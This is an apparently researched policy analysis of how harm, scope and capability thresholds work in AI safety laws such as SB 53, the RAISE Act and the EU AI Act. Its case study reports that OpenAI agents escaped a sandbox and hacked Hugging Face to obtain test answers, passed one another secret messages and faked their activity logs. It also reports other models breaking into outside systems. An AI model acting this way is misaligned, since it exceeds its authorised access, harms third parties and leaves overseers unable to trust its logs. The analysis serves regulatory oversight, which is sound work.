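# Fixed Severity Thresholds in AI Risk Rules: How They Age, How They Distort Behaviour, and How to Set and Update Them

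## The AI rules that depend on a fixed number

Many safety rules apply only when a measured quantity passes a fixed number, called the threshold. For decades, US pipeline and railroad companies have reported accidents when the damage passes a dollar threshold. Legislators have recently put similar thresholds into laws on artificial intelligence, based on the number of people killed or injured, dollars of damage, company revenue, or the amount of computation used to train a model. The trigger is the whole rule, which consists of the quantity measured, the threshold, the method of counting and the duty that follows. It also matters who can change the threshold later, and in the new US state laws that is mostly the legislature alone.

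California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

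The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The enacted text makes these conditions on the incident, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them alongside the harm figures as if any one were enough. A model that might escape its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably lead to harm above one of the two numbers.

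### The parts of the trigger

California's legislators set one threshold in people and another in dollars, and exceeding either is enough. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an incident with 5 deaths and 46 serious injuries is over the threshold, but one with 50 deaths and no serious injuries is not. For most of the law's duties, a company estimates the harm a model could do or help someone do, and compares that estimate with the threshold before any harm occurs.

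SB 53's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Summaries tend to blur them. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a small error in writing 50 or more people and at least $1 billion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the law, makes a larger one. It describes a risk of "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. The word "including" comes before the figure, so OpenAI may intend something wider, but a company that estimated only deaths would put fewer scenarios over the threshold than SB 53 does.

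The counting rule in a trigger determines which losses go into the total, over what period, and when the estimate becomes final. SB 53 counts only harm arising from a single incident. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count. The law also excludes harm from a frontier model working with other software if the model did not contribute materially, risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government. It does not define "incident", set a period, or name a method for valuing the damage. Two cyberattacks by the same model a week apart, each destroying $600 million of property, would therefore exceed the threshold if they counted as one incident but not if they counted as two.

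Several duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents", a category that partly depends on the same definition. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks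 the law without facing that penalty.

Changing the 50-person or $1 billion threshold would require the Legislature to pass another law. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. Nobody has a standing duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the two thresholds.

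### Harm triggers, scope triggers and capability thresholds

The catastrophic-risk definition is a harm trigger, which means it depends on actual or foreseeable damage or injury. AI rules also use two other kinds of cutoff, and the three are easy to confuse because companies and lawmakers call them all thresholds.

A scope trigger decides which companies or models a law covers. SB 53's main one is training compute of 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later training that materially changes the model, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past that number, so the law can cover it before the model exists. A second scope trigger, which applies on top of the first, is $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A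 company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold has to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report incidents, but it needs no framework.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a broad goal. The definition contains no number, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened"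 one is.

OpenAI's Astra, the first model to reach that level, shows that a capability threshold can trigger safeguards before the developer has confirmed that a model meets it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in the unreleased model. It tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to all of its work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. More than three weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers that one has happened, so uncertainty can postpone the report.

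The three kinds connect in SB 53. The scope triggers determine which companies are covered. Each large company must then write its own thresholds for judging whether its models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the harm trigger defines "catastrophic". If the Legislature raised the harm trigger's $1 billion figure to $5 billion, the wording of every company's capability thresholds would stay the same, but the harm they exist to prevent would change.

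### The numbers in five rules

New York and Illinois have since adopted California's figures. New York's Legislature first passed the RAISE Act in a different form, then replaced the whole text with one close to SB 53, printed as bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025, including the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of California and New York, therefore give an outdated scope trigger ($100 million spent on compute) and outdated penalties (up to $30 million).

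Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 (law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force.

The table sets these beside the European Union's AI Act, which dates from 2024, and one company's own definition of severe harm.

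| Rule | Number | Reporting deadline | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Harm: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Scope: more than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The Legislature. A state department recommends changes to the scope definitions yearly |
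| RAISE Act, New York (from January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The Legislature. A state office recommends updates yearly from 2028 and can write implementing rules, with no express power to reset the numbers |
| AI Safety Measures Act, Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The General Assembly. A state agency recommends updates yearly from 2029 |
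| EU AI Act | Scope: more than 10^25 operations. Harm: no number in the definition of "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission can amend the compute number; EU legislators control the harm definition |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None | OpenAI |

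The three states use the same severity thresholds but different reporting deadlines. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the 72 hours in Illinois and New York are much shorter than California's 15 days. In Illinois and New York, the clock starts when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for certainty. California's clock starts on "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it has not discovered billion-dollar damage until the losses have been totalled.

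Besides making rules to implement the law, New York's office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements where it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could in principle ask companies for information about events that don't meet the harm trigger, without changing the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The law has not yet taken effect, so the extent of this power is untested.

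The EU's AI Act treats harm quite differently. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to the death of even one person or serious harm to a person's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no monetary threshold for property damage, so whether it is "serious" is a matter of judgement. The Act's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, one tenth of California's. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, though its provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the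 Council can block.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy for the most dangerous abilities of its models, sets a far higher threshold for severe harm than any of the laws do. Its "thousands" of people is at least 40 times California's figure, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times. The dollar figure also covers more, because economic damage includes lost business as well as damaged property. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also cover many lesser harms.

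OpenAI thus uses two definitions at once. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has the legal figures, and OpenAI has named it as its framework under SB 53. A large developer that materially changes its SB 53 framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This duty does not cover the *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI can revise the severe-harm figures there without triggering it. The company may already be doing so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

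### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

SB 53's reporting duty covers four kinds of event. In the section that governs reports, they are:

1. Someone without authority gets into a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
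4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion does not apply to stolen weights or loss of control, where a single injury is enough. It does apply to the second kind of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also applies to the fourth kind, deception, through the words "catastrophic risk", although deception can be reportable without causing any harm. The wording of the second kind is somewhat unclear. On the natural reading, the harm itself must exceed one of the two numbers, because a risk of that size materialises only when harm of that size occurs. On a looser reading, an attack that killed ten people but could foreseeably have killed hundreds would also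 count.

On the natural reading, property damage therefore matters only when it exceeds $1 billion and counts as a catastrophic risk that has occurred. If thieves copied a model's weights and used them to do $400 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first kind or the second.

Law firms and think tanks have described this differently, partly because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition above is in the Business and Professions Code, with the reporting duty. The other is in the Labor Code, with the whistleblower protections, and for incidents involving stolen model weights it includes damage to or loss of property as well as death and injury. The Labor Code definition is used to identify the "covered employees" whom the law protects, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk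 of critical safety incidents. It widens that group but does not add to what a company must report.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the reporting duty in wording that matches the Labor Code. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) has the right wording for stolen weights, but leaves out deception and places the reporting duty on large frontier developers alone. The Future of Privacy Forum includes "major property damage" under loss of control, which is in neither definition in the enacted law. Late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

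Outsiders will have little chance to see how companies apply the definitions. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

### Ageing and distorted behaviour

A threshold ages when its number stays the same while the conditions that gave the number its meaning change. Inflation makes $1 billion a smaller loss every year, so a harm trigger set at that amount gradually covers less severe events. Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations, so a compute trigger gradually misses more capable models.

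A threshold distorts behaviour when people change what they do or report because a duty begins at that number. A company near the threshold has a reason to estimate damage on the low side or to count one incident as two. When companies do this, the regulator's records contain too few incidents just above the threshold.

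## Choosing what the trigger measures

Before setting a numerical threshold, a rule-maker has to decide what triggers the duty. A duty to report can start when harm has occurred, when a dangerous event has occurred regardless of harm, or when an event that did little damage reveals a weakness that could cause much more damage next time. This choice determines which events a regulator hears about, and how early.

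### Harm, dangerous events and near misses

A harm trigger produces reports only about events that have already killed or injured people or destroyed property. It misses events where luck or a quick response prevented the damage, and events whose damage is still to come. If a thief copies a model's weights in March and uses them in an attack in October, a harm trigger gives the regulator no report to act on until October. The developer knows what its model did but often doesn't know what harm followed, because hospitals, police, insurers and victims hold most of that information.

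A pre-harm trigger starts the reporting duty when an event on a fixed list occurs, such as the theft of weights, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The term comes from *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether reporting rules detect the incidents they are meant to cover. Reports arrive early, but only for events the drafters thought to list. The evidence is usually in the developer's own logs, so the regulator depends on the company to look for it.

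A near-miss trigger covers events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In one case that Gomez and colleagues studied, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was small, but criminals with the same access could have done a great deal. Near-miss reports can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but they require someone to judge how bad an event might have been, and people will disagree about that.

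Developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it, a problem that Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry. The people who could measure the harm cannot see the event that caused it. Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that industries with long experience of high risk routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

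### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later lawsuit, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. Nobody has reported a death or an injury.

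SB 53 covers stolen, altered or improperly accessed weights only if death or bodily injury results. Published accounts of the attack describe stolen credentials and datasets, not weights. Even if the agents had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the event would not have counted as this kind of incident, because it injured nobody.

Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack did not meet this trigger either, for the same reason. It is also disputed whether OpenAI lost control at all. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the event as a loss of control. At a legislative hearing on August 10, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, declined to classify the event legally while the company was still investigating. He said that the term has technical and legal meanings,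 and that the company considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A company could argue that it had kept control under the first criterion, since the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them.

Under the clause on harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, the agents' conduct fits the definition well. They carried out a cyberattack, apparently with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm, which was access to five datasets and parts of two companies' systems, falls far short of $1 billion of property damage. On the looser reading of this clause, which considers foreseeable harm, someone would have to show that this attack, aimed at test answers, carried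 a material risk of harm on that scale.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, and it is the hardest to rule out. It has four elements:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which drew on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR. This element looks fairly strong.
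- **An aim of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents wanted the test answers, and getting past OpenAI's controls was a means to that end. A faked log is easier to describe as an attack on monitoring than an escape is.
- **Behaviour outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The agents were in an evaluation, but its purpose was to measure hacking. SB 53 exempts only tests meant to provoke deception of the developer, so the exemption probably does not apply. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test without safety filters invites exactly this.
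- **A material increase in catastrophic risk.** This element brings back the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The agents broke into a well-resourced company without human direction, which is evidence of a dangerous ability. Whether it shows a materially higher risk of harm on that scale is a matter of judgement.

LawAI, a legal research institute, reached a similar view. It concluded that the other three kinds did not apply, and that the breach might meet one or more elements of the deception clause but was far less clearly a match for all of them. This possible match is the closest there is to an argument that OpenAI had to report the attack.

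All four kinds also require a frontier model, so none can apply to a model at or below the compute threshold of 10^26 training operations. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving other general-purpose models but does not require it.

### What officials, reporters and the bill's author said

The state's position was that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the company "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which threshold, even after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, listed the compute, spending, injury and damage figures. When she asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, he gave no number. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cyber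 incident.

KQED reported that the law did not apply because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's description of that exclusion is broader than the statute's wording. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for the August hearing, also describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both accounts leave out deception. The usual explanation, that nobody died and the damage was too small, therefore rules out three kinds of incident but does not address deception, the kind that might have applied.

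State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong, but that more work remained because AI was progressing rapidly. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because the bill could be triggered in several ways. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, and to submit to yearly outside audits. Wiener did not specify which part would have applied to the attack, so his claim is hard to check.

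The gap in SB 53 was partly deliberate, a product of the late amendments. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about a serious attack that does less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attorney general sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. This is consistent with the view that SB 53 did not apply, but it does not settle the question about deception.

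A near-miss trigger could have required an earlier report, before the agents reached Hugging Face. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack, and Mission Local reported that the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

But any trigger depends on someone noticing the event. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, and SB 53's deadline runs from the developer's discovery. Hugging Face could have reported the incident to the state, because SB 53 allows members of the public to do so, but only developers have a duty to report. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases it had missed in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

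Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' public accounts of the summer's incidents were probably more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would have produced. But the attorney general's complaint gives a reason not to rely on them. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 of them public.

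### A stress test of reporting criteria

Gomez and colleagues finished their study before the Hugging Face attack, but it deals with the same problem across a wider range of cases. They built a set of criteria from AI law and from rules in health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and applied it to ten documented incidents. The aim was to decide which incidents need international coordination ("escalate"), which call for shared information or support ("alert") and which need neither ("discard"). Assessors ask eight questions in order:

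1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military use, rule it out?
3. Is it on a short list of events that call for escalation whatever the harm? The list has three entries: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors treat them as one.
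5. Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | On the short list |
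| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Many smaller harms, taken together |
| Researchers entered Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Many smaller harms, taken together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the severity level, but a sign of wider risk |
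| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-made news | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders, hard to reverse |
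| A Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders, hard to reverse |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign, and less well where harm built up slowly. Gomez and colleagues count the Grok images and the psychological harm as successes, because grouping many small cases let assessors see a severe harm. But they also report that neither incident reached the "severe" level in any single category of their scale. Each scored one level lower in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The assessors therefore escalated both on their overall judgement, without support from the scale.

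The sample is small, and different assessors might have reached different results, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested criteria they had designed themselves. The study is better evidence about which kinds of incident are hard to classify than about how often existing laws miss them.

From the test and from their reading of the EU AI Act and SB 53, the researchers identified four design patterns that lead to under-detection:

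**Waiting for confirmed harm.** SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm before a report is due, even when the harm will appear later and elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53 as covering stolen model weights when the theft leads to property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower provisions. The reporting duty is narrower, so it leaves out more of these events than they describe.

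SB 53's thresholds apply to each incident separately, so they can miss harm that adds up across many smaller incidents. At its peak, Grok's image feature produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and each one might rank as a moderate harm. The EU's DORA rules for financial firms require them to add related incidents together.

Under the EU AI Act, developers have no agreed way to tell from their data when a harm to health becomes "serious". SB 53 sets precise numbers, but they leave out moderate harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below both of SB 53's figures.

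Some harms are continuous, with no start date, no end and no single incident to report, so rules built around incidents do not fit them.

### Lists of events that always count

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations offer an alternative to waiting for harm. As Gomez and colleagues describe them, countries must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that spreads between people. A threshold of 50 deaths would make little sense for smallpox, because the best chance to contain it would have passed by then. The duty also applies whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, whereas SB 53's deception clause depends partly on what the model was trying to do.

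The short list in the stress test is modelled on this approach. Gomez and colleagues would reserve it for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The Hugging Face attack clearly met the last condition, because OpenAI had the records of its agents' behaviour while Hugging Face had the evidence of the break-in.

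The comparison with disease works better for some AI events than for others. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and an investigator can often establish whether someone copied a file of weights, but no comparable test exists for loss of control. In the stress test, the researchers classed the case of the agent that targeted a programmer as loss of control. It came out as an alert, even though their short list includes loss of control by the developer. The agent's operator and underlying model were unknown. An always-report rule replaces disputes about how much harm occurred with disputes about whether the event occurred, so it works only if a company can recognise the event in its own records. "An agent gained access to an outside system without permission" would be easier to apply than "loss of control".

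### Watching for changes in ongoing harm

Neither a harm threshold nor a list of events works well for harm that occurs continuously. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have to report it indefinitely; otherwise, the regulator would never hear of it.

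Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which the regulator establishes a normal rate for a harm and requires a report when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Suppose the normal rate were 0.07% and the tolerance 0.02 percentage points. A rise to 0.10% would exceed the tolerance and trigger a report. It would mean roughly 200,000 more people a week, even though no single conversation caused it. Financial firms already compare fraud losses with a baseline, and the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to a service is intolerable.

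Under the proposal, regulators and companies would first agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measured in 1.5 million conversations overlap, but nobody can add them together. Companies would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. A regulator would need both steps before it could set tolerances for sudden rises, sustained increases and the crossing of a fixed level.

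The fixed level matters because a rule based only on change treats today's rate as acceptable. A harm that stayed high without rising would never lead to a report, and a developer with a bad starting record would get a more generous baseline than a careful one. Reliable baselines are also hard to establish, because AI companies hold most of the relevant conversations and too few incidents have been recorded. Tolerance-based monitoring will therefore have to come later, but a regulator could begin now with the shared definitions.

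### The case for harm triggers

One advantage of harm triggers is clarity, as the Hugging Face case shows. The fact that the attack injured nobody was enough to rule out two of SB 53's four kinds of incident. The deception clause required a legal analysis of four elements, and the outcome is still uncertain. Clear triggers help a company that has 15 days to decide whether it must report, and a prosecutor who has to prove a violation.

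Deaths and injuries are also hard to dispute. Hospitals and coroners record them independently of the developer, while a company can argue for months over whether it lost control of a model. Property damage is easier to dispute because SB 53 doesn't specify how to value it and the developer may make the estimate.

Harm triggers also limit the number of reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that high volumes of alerts already burden the staff who check them, and that balancing sensitivity against workload may become harder as AI systems grow. A duty to report every anomaly could make the serious ones harder to spot. It might also discourage testing, since a company that does not look for dangerous behaviour has nothing to report. SB 53 reduces that risk by exempting tests designed to elicit deception.

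How clear a trigger needs to be depends on the duty it sets off. A harm trigger suits a duty with heavy consequences, such as a large penalty, because both sides need to know exactly when it applies. A duty to send a short report can tolerate more doubtful cases. Under SB 53, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports like this on the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged would have been manageable.

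A harm trigger set at 50 people or $1 billion may also produce no reports for years, which would defeat much of the law's purpose. The legislators wrote in SB 53's opening findings that incident reporting should keep public authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

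A rule can combine these triggers by keeping a harm threshold for its heaviest duties, requiring prompt reports of a few events that a developer can identify from its own logs, and collecting near misses through simpler reports. International aviation rules require the investigation of near misses without assigning blame, which gives airlines less reason to hide them. In California, large developers could include a count of near misses in the summaries of internal risk assessments that they already send the state.

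## Setting the level of the threshold

After choosing what to measure, a rule-maker has to decide how much of it should trigger the duty to report. If the threshold is high, companies file few reports and the regulator learns little from them, but if it is low, people have to write, read and store a steady flow of reports that are mostly about minor events.

Regulators want reports for two purposes, which call for different thresholds. An agency needs one prompt report to respond to an emergency, but dozens to learn how often a kind of event happens, what causes it and whether it is getting worse. California's figures are too high for the second purpose because so few events are that large. They also do little for the first. An attack that killed 50 people would probably be in the news well before a developer's 15 days ran out, so the state would mainly learn from the report what part a model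 had played.

### How many reports a threshold produces

Small losses are common and large ones are rare. For many kinds of accident and disaster, the number of events above a given size falls roughly as a power law:

N(above T) = N₀ × (T/T₀)^(−a)

- **N(above T)** is the expected number of events a year with losses above the threshold, T.
- **T₀** is a smaller reference loss, low enough that events above it are common and easy to count.
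- **N₀** is the number of events a year above T₀.
- **a** is the exponent, which determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, a tenfold increase in the threshold cuts the number of reports to a tenth. If a is higher, the number falls faster.

Suppose that 2,000 events a year each do more than $1 million of damage. A $1 billion threshold is 1,000 times higher. If the exponent a is 1, the count also falls by a factor of 1,000, which leaves 2 events a year. If a = 0.7, it falls by a factor of about 126, which leaves about 16. If a = 1.3, it falls by a factor of about 7,900, which leaves about one event every four years. The 2,000 events and the exponents are illustrative and do not come from data on AI incidents.

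| Threshold | Events a year if a = 0.7 | If a = 1 | If a = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $10 million | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| $100 million | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| $500 million | 26 | 4 | 0.6 |
| $1 billion | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |

A regulator that expects one report every four years cannot learn much from a period without any. Three years without a report would rule out, with 95% confidence, only true rates above about one a year. Even at two reports a year, a real increase is hard to distinguish from chance, because four or more reports would arrive in about one year in seven with no change in the underlying rate. At 16 a year, a doubling of the rate would stand out within twelve months.

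The exponent also matters far more at high thresholds. The highest and lowest counts in the table differ by a factor of 4 at $10 million and by a factor of about 63 at $1 billion. A legislature that picks $1 billion without data on smaller losses therefore has little idea whether to expect a report every month or every few years. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose that analysts give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which is not far above the range at $1 billion.

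A rule-maker can also start with the number of reports an agency could use and solve for the threshold: T = T₀ × (N₀/N)^(1/a). In this example, getting 20 reports a year would require a threshold of $100 million if a = 1, about $720 million if a = 0.7 and about $35 million if a = 1.3.

A high threshold can be reasonable when the exponent a is low. If a is 1 or less, the few largest events cause most of the damage, so a regulator that hears only about those still hears about most of the harm. But if a = 1.3, events above $1 billion account for only about 13% of the damage from all events above $1 million, averaged over a long period.

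Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A regulator that received twice as many reports would therefore need usage figures to know whether AI had become more dangerous. A single database entry can also cover many cases. When the researchers searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, because a few of them described whole populations of users.

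Existing databases are also a poor basis for estimating the exponent. They draw on news reports, which Mengesha and colleagues say favour acute and dramatic events. If small incidents are missing more often than large ones, a power law fitted to the data will have too low an exponent and predict too many disasters.

### Where the AI numbers came from

None of the legislative documents on the AI thresholds contains a calculation like this one. The numbers changed several times between 2024 and 2025, as the table shows for the two California bills.

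| Version | People | Damage | Which developers or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations |
| SB 53, changes agreed with the committee in July | Same | Same | Adds more than $100 million in yearly revenue |
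| SB 53, September 2, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |

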